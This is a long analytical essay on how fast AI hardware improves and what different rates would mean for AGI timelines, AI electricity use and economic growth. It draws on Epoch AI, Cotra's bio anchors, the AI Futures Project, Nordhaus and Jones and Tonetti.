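Nvidia's RTX 4090 reached about 8×10^13 FLOP/s in 2022. If GPU speeds rose from there to the top of Epoch's range and then stopped, they would improve by an average of 2.5 percent a year over a century. That is the closest any of these forecasts comes to the slow test rate of 2 percent.

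Epoch didn't intend the projection as a forecast of all AI hardware, though. It leaves out three-dimensional chips and tensor cores, the circuits in AI chips that multiply matrices. Nvidia's Rubin uses tensor cores to reach 4 times the top of the projected range on 16-bit numbers and 35 times on 4-bit numbers. The projection is for 32-bit arithmetic, so these speeds don't refute it, but they show that a 32-bit ceiling does little to limit AI.

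The size limit has a similar problem. Epoch used the nanometer figures in manufacturing process names to approximate transistor size, since the two had moved together in the past. But the figure for IBM's latest process is already below 1 nanometer, close to Epoch's hard limit, so the figures could reach the limit well before the transistors do.

Epoch also converted its ceiling into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar. That appears to be a mistake, because a whole GPU at the ceiling would do that much computation in three years. Dividing by a GPU price of $10,000 would give 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar. The H100 has already reached the top of that range on 8-bit numbers.

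### What the anchors forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander wrote that Cotra's median date of about 2050 looked some twenty years too late. He concluded that her large error was in software, not hardware. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they had improved by about 200 percent a year. Using John Crox's 2025 comparison of her estimates with Epoch's data, Alexander judged that she had been close on both spending and the price of computation.

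Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no system can yet do. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system was by then an easy task.

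By Alexander's totals, little of the error in Cotra's forecast could have come from hardware. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, about three times as much. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 (3.0 divided by 1.3), which leaves a factor of only 1.3 for hardware, spending and the length of training runs together. Cotra had ignored the length of runs, and that omission alone could explain the remaining factor, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

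Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model had the same weakness. It added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's figures into it, the date became 2030.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had criticized the anchors report for relying almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. With enough decades of exponential growth, any amount of computation becomes affordable. Alexander answered that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption never mattered much. That answer works only for people who expect AGI soon, not for those who think it needs many more orders of magnitude of computation.

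In 1999, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) counts this among the early forecasts that have held up well. But hardware has fallen far behind the accelerating curve he projected. A plausible date is therefore weak evidence that the hardware rate behind it was right.

### Rates in current forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's hardware supplement, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. It attributed a factor of 1.35 to better chips and 1.65 to the production of more chips.

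The 1.35 figure is for performance per unit of chip area, not per dollar or joule. Dean also projected that the total cost of owning the equivalent of one H100 would fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, and that the data center power it needs would fall from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55. These declines amount to gains of 35 percent a year in price-performance and 24 percent a year in energy efficiency. The hardware rate is therefore ordinary, even in a scenario known for fast AI progress. Dean expected AI to automate some chip design in 2027, but to raise average chip performance per unit of area only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's.

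Dean predicted that Rubin would perform 6×10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, six times as many as the H100. Rubin's listed speed is a third lower than that. On 8-bit numbers, however, Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H100, so the predicted sixfold gain was too high for the 16-bit format but too low for the 8-bit one.

Dean expected a shortage of wafer capacity to slow the growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the improvement would account for 57 percent of the total growth, up from 37 percent.

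Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a separate scenario, projects a similar slowdown. Growth in AI computing capacity falls from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. The forecast measures capacity in gigawatts, so gains in energy efficiency would add to this growth. If efficiency rose 24 percent a year, as Dean's figures imply, it would account for about half of the yearly growth in computation by 2031.

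Some near-term forecasts assume faster improvement. Epoch AI suggested that leading developers might increase their power capacity 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026 and their computing capacity about fourfold. That would require 33 to 60 percent more computation per watt in one year. The H100's successors in the Blackwell generation improved more slowly, at 9 to 19 percent a year on 8-bit numbers. Rubin does about 2.7 times as much 8-bit computation per joule as the H100, so a developer that bought enough Rubin chips could achieve the required gain.

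Cotra estimated the computation needed by comparison with biology. The AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Model* instead extends the trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, then adjusts for computation, labor and AI's own contribution to research. In most of its simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress toward AGI. Its median date for a superhuman AI programmer was about five years later than in the group's previous model, and slower growth in computation and labor together caused only about one of those years.

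### Hardware's share of the growth

In logarithmic terms, Epoch AI's growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and 1.49-fold for price-performance put hardware's share at

ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 = 25 percent

Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for nearly all the rest. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives 5.2, slightly more than the measured fivefold growth. That is a good match, given that the trends were measured over different periods.

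The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and better hardware price-performance accounts for 44 percent of that growth. The share is lower for the largest training runs because their developers have increased their budgets faster than the rest of the industry.

Cotra, however, assumed that spending would eventually grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year. With price-performance still improving 49 percent a year, better hardware would then account for 93 percent of the growth in training compute.

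The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase in training compute would take at different rates of hardware improvement, first with spending growing as it does now and then with spending growing 3 percent a year.

| Annual gain in price-performance | Spending grows as now | Spending grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 years | 140 years |
| 18% (tournament) | 5.0 years | 35 years |
| 32% (Cotra) | 4.6 years | 22 years |
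| 49% (measured since 2023) | 4.3 years | 16 years |
| 100% | 3.6 years | 10 years |

Replacing the tournament's rate with Cotra's shortens the forecast by less than five months while spending grows at its present pace, but by about 13 years once spending has slowed. A large error in the hardware rate can therefore leave a forecast of AGI by the early 2030s roughly right, but would make a forecast for the second half of the century substantially wrong.

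These times are based on computation alone and ignore its effect on software. Barnett doubted that algorithms would keep improving as fast if hardware slowed, because researchers would have less computation for testing new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this dependence in a model of the length of software tasks that AI agents complete successfully half the time. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, algorithms improve only through experiments that use computation, so slower growth in computation slows progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms. In one case, this delays a milestone from 2029 to 2033.

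The model assumes that AI cannot speed up software research enough to make up for scarce computation. If it can, slower hardware would cause a shorter delay. If it can't, hardware would matter more than its 25 percent share of the growth in training compute implies, because some of the progress credited to software would also depend on better chips.

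## What different rates mean for electricity use and the economy

Faster hardware cuts the electricity each operation needs, but total use can still rise, because people buy more computing as it gets cheaper. The effect on economic growth depends mostly on how far computers can replace other inputs, especially labor. If computing stays at 2 percent of costs, hardware that doubles in efficiency every year adds only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. But if computers can do nearly all work, much slower hardware improvement could still make growth accelerate.

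### How much power AI would need

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. Chip sales give a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips, which would draw 10.5 GW at 700 watts each. Chips use about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, so the total would be about 26 GW.

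If the world wanted this much AI computing a century from now, the power needed would depend only on how efficient the hardware had become. If efficiency improved by 2 percent a year, the computing would need about 4 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. At 16 percent, it would need 11 kilowatts, about as much as nine American homes use on average. At 40 percent, it would need less than a ten-thousandth of a watt. Rates of 40 and 100 percent would both break the Landauer limit unless the computers were reversible.

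But demand is growing much faster than efficiency. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The power that each year's new chips need grows by

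growth in computing sold ÷ growth in energy efficiency = 2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8-fold a year

The next table repeats this for the other rates. It also shows when the total would match average electricity generation in the United States (about 500 GW) and the world (about 3,600 GW).

| Annual gain in energy efficiency | Growth in new chips' power | AI matches US generation | AI matches world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
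| 2% | 2.45-fold | mid-2029 | 2031 |
| 16% | 2.16-fold | late 2029 | 2032 |
| 40% | 1.79-fold | late 2030 | 2034 |
| 100% | 1.25-fold | mid-2035 | 2044 |

These dates assume that about 13 of the 30 GW went into service in 2025, that nobody retires old chips, and that power for cooling and other equipment grows in proportion. They show that sales of computing can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for much longer at any of the first three rates. Raising the efficiency gain from 2 to 40 percent a year would delay the American date by less than a year and a half. The dates are not forecasts, because AI can't use all of a country's electricity.

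Official forecasts assume much slower growth. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, the International Energy Agency expected in 2025 that data centers of all kinds would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average of 108 GW, or 3 percent of the world's electricity, and assumes growth of about 15 percent a year. On the 40 percent path in the table, AI alone would have about 540 GW of capacity by the end of 2030. Data centers don't always run at full capacity, but that can't explain a fivefold gap. Either the forecast is much too low or growth in chip sales will soon slow sharply.

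So far, construction of the largest sites has kept up. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3-fold a year. But money could become the limit at about the same time as electricity. If the amount of computing sold grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.49-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If that spending grew 1.7-fold a year, it would exceed a tenth of world output in about five years.

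Hardware matters much more once the supply of power limits growth. If the power available for new chips grew 15 percent a year, the amount of computing sold could grow by a factor of 1.17 a year with efficiency improving 2 percent a year, 1.33 at 16 percent, 1.6 at 40 percent and 2.3 at 100 percent.

Data centers have few other ways to save power. Companies once saved a lot of power by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to cloud data centers. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI developers started in modern data centers, so future savings have to come from better chips, better models and fuller use of the machines.

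### The rebound effect

The table above assumes that demand does not change with efficiency. In practice, people use more computing when it becomes cheaper, which offsets some or all of the savings. Economists call this the rebound effect.

How much the use of computing rises when it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is η and the price falls to 1/f of its old level, use rises by a factor of f^η. If energy efficiency also improves by a factor of f, electricity use changes by a factor of f^(η − 1). When the price halves and efficiency doubles, electricity use falls by 29 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 19 percent if it is 1.25.

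American consumer data in Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) suggest an elasticity slightly above 1. The relative price of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year, and its share of spending rose by 4.7 percent a year. If the falling price caused all of that increase, the elasticity was about 1.2. The same method would give about 2.3 for sales of AI chips, but much of that demand came from AI becoming more useful, not from cheaper chips.

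With an elasticity of 1.25, electricity use rises as hardware improves. If hardware improved by 2, 16, 40 or 100 percent a year, electricity use would grow by 0.5, 4, 9 or 19 percent a year, respectively. Coyle and Hampton likewise note that demand for computing has grown as its price has fallen, partly because software has become more wasteful.

A chip that saves energy without getting cheaper has a much smaller rebound. Electricity is about a tenth of the cost of running an AI chip, so doubling energy efficiency alone cuts the total cost by 5 percent. With an elasticity of 1.25, use rises by about 7 percent and electricity consumption falls by 47 percent. But the owner of a data center that can't get more power would probably use all the saved power to run more chips.

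### The direct contribution to growth

Growth accounting is a method for dividing economic growth among its sources. It weights each input by its share of costs. If computing makes up 2 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 0.2 percent less. For steady improvement, the rule is

contribution to growth ≈ computing's share of costs × logarithmic rate of improvement

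| Annual improvement | Logarithmic rate | Added to annual growth at a 2% share | Effect on output after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 0.04 points | 1.04× |
| 16% | 14.8% | 0.3 points | 1.3× |
| 40% | 33.6% | 0.7 points | 2.0× |
| 100% | 69.3% | 1.4 points | 4.0× |

An economy that grows 2 percent a year becomes about seven times as large in a century. By this calculation, hardware that became 10^30 times as efficient would only quadruple output, which is less than ordinary growth achieves in the same time.

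The calculation leaves out discoveries people make using computers. It also assumes that computing's share of costs never changes, which is unlikely if computing becomes 10^30 times cheaper and nothing else does.

### Why the share can change

Whether computing's share of spending rises or falls as it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity is 1, an insurer that processes claims with computers and clerks uses 1 percent more computing per clerk, and computing's share of its costs stays the same. If the elasticity is 1.25, the insurer uses 1.25 percent more and the share rises. If the elasticity is below 1, the share falls, because the insurer still needs nearly as many clerks however cheap computers become.

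Nordhaus gives an example with an elasticity of 1.25. Computers start at 2 percent of spending and get 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. Their share then grows by 10 × (1.25 − 1) = 2.5 percent a year and reaches about 2.6 percent after a decade. The United States followed almost exactly this pattern after 2000.

Over a century, the effect on growth can become much larger. With the same elasticity and starting share, computing would take about 790 years to reach half of all costs if it improved by 2 percent a year relative to everything else, 105 years at 16 percent, 46 years at 40 percent and 22 years at 100 percent. Once computing made up half of all costs, a 40 percent annual improvement would add about 17 percentage points to growth instead of 0.7.

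With an elasticity below 1, the contribution fades away. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the most that an economy could gain if an input with share s became infinitely productive:

output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With a share of 2 percent, infinite productivity would raise output by 2 percent if the elasticity, σ, is 0.5 and by 6 percent if it is 0.75. Doubling every year for a century couldn't add more than that, so the rate of hardware improvement hardly matters in this case.

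The historical elasticity for computing seems to have been close to 1. A chart in a May 2026 talk by Jones shows that information technology has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent of US GDP since the 1980s, while the price of computing collapsed. There is no sign of that share heading toward 100 percent. Using a share nearer 4 percent would double the contributions in the growth table.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

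Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean a point after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. In a simulation, he held labor constant, let information capital (such as computers and software) improve by 10 percent a year, and set the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1.25. Growth stayed modest for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Labor's share of income shrank toward zero, but wages were growing by 200 percent a year by year 80 because total output was growing so fast.

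An economy approaching such a point should show several signs in advance. Nordhaus looked for seven of them in US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Products with the fastest price declines take a growing share of spending | Their share fell slightly | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | No |
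| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital, adjusted for quality, grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | No |
| Information capital takes a growing share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012 | Yes |
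| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

He then extended the two positive trends to the point where growth would pass 20 percent a year. In the simulation, growth passed that rate when capital's share of income was about 80 percent. If the trends continued, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the point of 20 percent growth. Even these two signs were ambiguous, because housing or measurement error may explain much of the rise in capital's share, and computers themselves fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of all capital between 1990 and 2012.

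Some technologists objected that official statistics omit the value of free online services. Nordhaus estimated that Americans' personal time on the internet was worth about 0.7 percent of GDP in 2015. Leaving out that value would have lowered measured productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year since 1995.

A better objection is that the tests assume the economy would approach a takeoff gradually. The data reflect what computers could do before 2015, when they couldn't write software or hold a conversation. If AI learns to do work that only people could do before, the elasticity rises, and past trends are a poor guide to what follows. The tests are good evidence that cheap computing hadn't set off a takeoff by 2014, but weak evidence about an economy in which AI can replace most workers.

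### The case for explosive growth

Since 2021 Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others have argued that AI could cause explosive growth by automating both production and research. An economy today can double its machines by investing, but not its workers, so each extra machine adds less. If AI and robots could do every job, reinvestment would double the workforce too. Output would double, and research with it, and better technology would make the next doubling faster.

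The simplest version needs only one equation. Let s be the share of output that people reinvest, A the yearly output per dollar of machines, and δ the share of machines that wear out each year. Then

growth in the number of machines = s × A − δ

Jones and Tonetti assume that the United States invests 20 percent of output, that its capital is worth 2.5 years of output (so A, the yearly output per unit of capital, is 0.4) and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percent a year. At present, A can't rise much because more machines need more people to work with them, but with full automation it could. If A doubled, the stock of machines would grow 11 percent a year, and if it doubled again, 27 percent.

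If A rose as fast as hardware improves, growth in the number of machines would pass 20 percent a year after about 57 years with hardware improving at 2 percent a year, 8 years at 16 percent, 3 years at 40 percent and under 2 years at 100 percent. Output would grow even faster, because each machine would also be improving. The choice of hardware rate would matter most in this case. But the case applies fully only if chips make up nearly all capital, since mines, motors and power stations don't improve as fast as chips.

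Forethought estimates how fast physical production could grow without much better robots. American factories produce about half the value of their own equipment and buildings each year, so they could double in about two years if they made only more factories. Forethought thinks good AI management could cut this to a year or less. Another calculation assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labor shortens it to about one year. As robots improve, doublings might eventually take days or weeks, given that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

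The factory estimate is probably too fast at the start, because factories also depend on mines, roads and power stations. Capital in the US economy is worth 2.5 years of output, so without any gain from AI, doubling it would take more than two years even if people consumed nothing. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Full automation need not lead to ever-faster growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all the work that growth depends on. Output then grows at the same rate as total computing power. If the number of chips stayed constant and hardware improved by 2, 16, 40 or 100 percent a year, the economy would grow at that same rate.

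Restrepo gets steady growth because he takes the path of computing power as given. In the machine equation, a richer economy buys more machines, so growth speeds up for as long as the machines improve. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make a related criticism and ask for models that include the production of computing. The physical limits on hardware would matter a great deal in such a model, because once A stopped rising, growth would settle at a constant rate until the economy ran short of energy or materials.

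### Weak links

The main argument against explosive growth is that production depends on many steps, and improving some of them makes the others more of a bottleneck. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument for AI in 2019. They also showed that growth could explode if AI automated every task in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so every task is essential. In their model, if AI did all the work that people now do at a computer, about a third of GDP, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth. If it did 95 percent of all tasks infinitely well and could never do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent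 a year.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual economic growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk a month later, Jones gave 13 percent for 2040 in the fast case. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary.

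The historical half of their work depends on an uncertain estimate of how many tasks each industry had automated, which they got by asking ChatGPT's research tool. Using that estimate, they calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across American business. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

Critics of the weak-link forecasts mostly dispute how fast automation will come and whether the last tasks left to automate are essential. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than even the fast case assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

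Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, an economy can keep growing if the tasks left to humans are supplementary, even if the amount of that work stays fixed. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people want to watch human athletes. If AI never replaced those athletes, that would hardly stop factories or power stations from multiplying. But if the last 5 percent of tasks included repairing power lines, the limit that Jones and Tonetti calculate would apply.

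*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor and the computing power for experiments, training and running AI researchers as possible bottlenecks to AI improving itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labor can replace computing, using data from four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the main model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. When the model allows for experiments growing as large as the leading AI systems, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, so adding researchers achieves little without more computing. Hardware would then limit software progress too. Four companies are too few to decide between the two models.

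Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), includes some bottlenecks, such as inputs in fixed supply, but leaves out others, such as rules that forbid automating certain jobs. It also uses a fixed number for how well AI and human labor substitute for each other, though this could change a great deal as AI improves.

Past economic growth can be used to argue for either slower or faster growth ahead. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) argues that the growth rate may have already peaked. The world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s, but by only about 3 percent after doubling in size three more times. Earlier in history, that many doublings had almost always brought faster growth. However, slower population growth explains part of the decline, and it would matter much less if AI could do the work. Vinding also discusses Hanson's opposing view that past jumps to faster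 growth suggest another within about 70 years, after which the economy would double every one or two weeks.

### When hardware is fast but growth is slow, and the reverse

Fast hardware has not been enough to speed up economic growth so far. The US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year throughout the rise of the computer. In Britain, labor productivity growth in the information and communication industries more than halved from 1998–2007 to 2008–2019. Coyle and Hampton conclude that a lack of computing power did not hold productivity back. Companies also needed to invest in skills and reorganize their work.

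Even if hardware improved by 100 percent a year, automation might not become worthwhile quickly. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Fast hardware improvement isn't necessary either, because better software and more chips can also expand what AI can do. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, according to Thompson and colleagues, while hardware became 45 times as efficient. If hardware had not improved, algorithms alone could have made up for the lost 45-fold gain in about three and a half years at that period's average pace. It would probably have taken longer in practice, since researchers would have had less computing for experiments.

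Suppose hardware stopped improving today, but better software let a $30,000 chip earn $15,000 a year after running costs. Owners who reinvested everything could increase the number of chips by 50 percent a year, not counting the replacement of old ones. That is fast enough to transform an economy. But with no gain in energy efficiency, AI's power use would also grow by 50 percent a year. Starting from 30 GW, it would match the world's present electricity generation in about 12 years.
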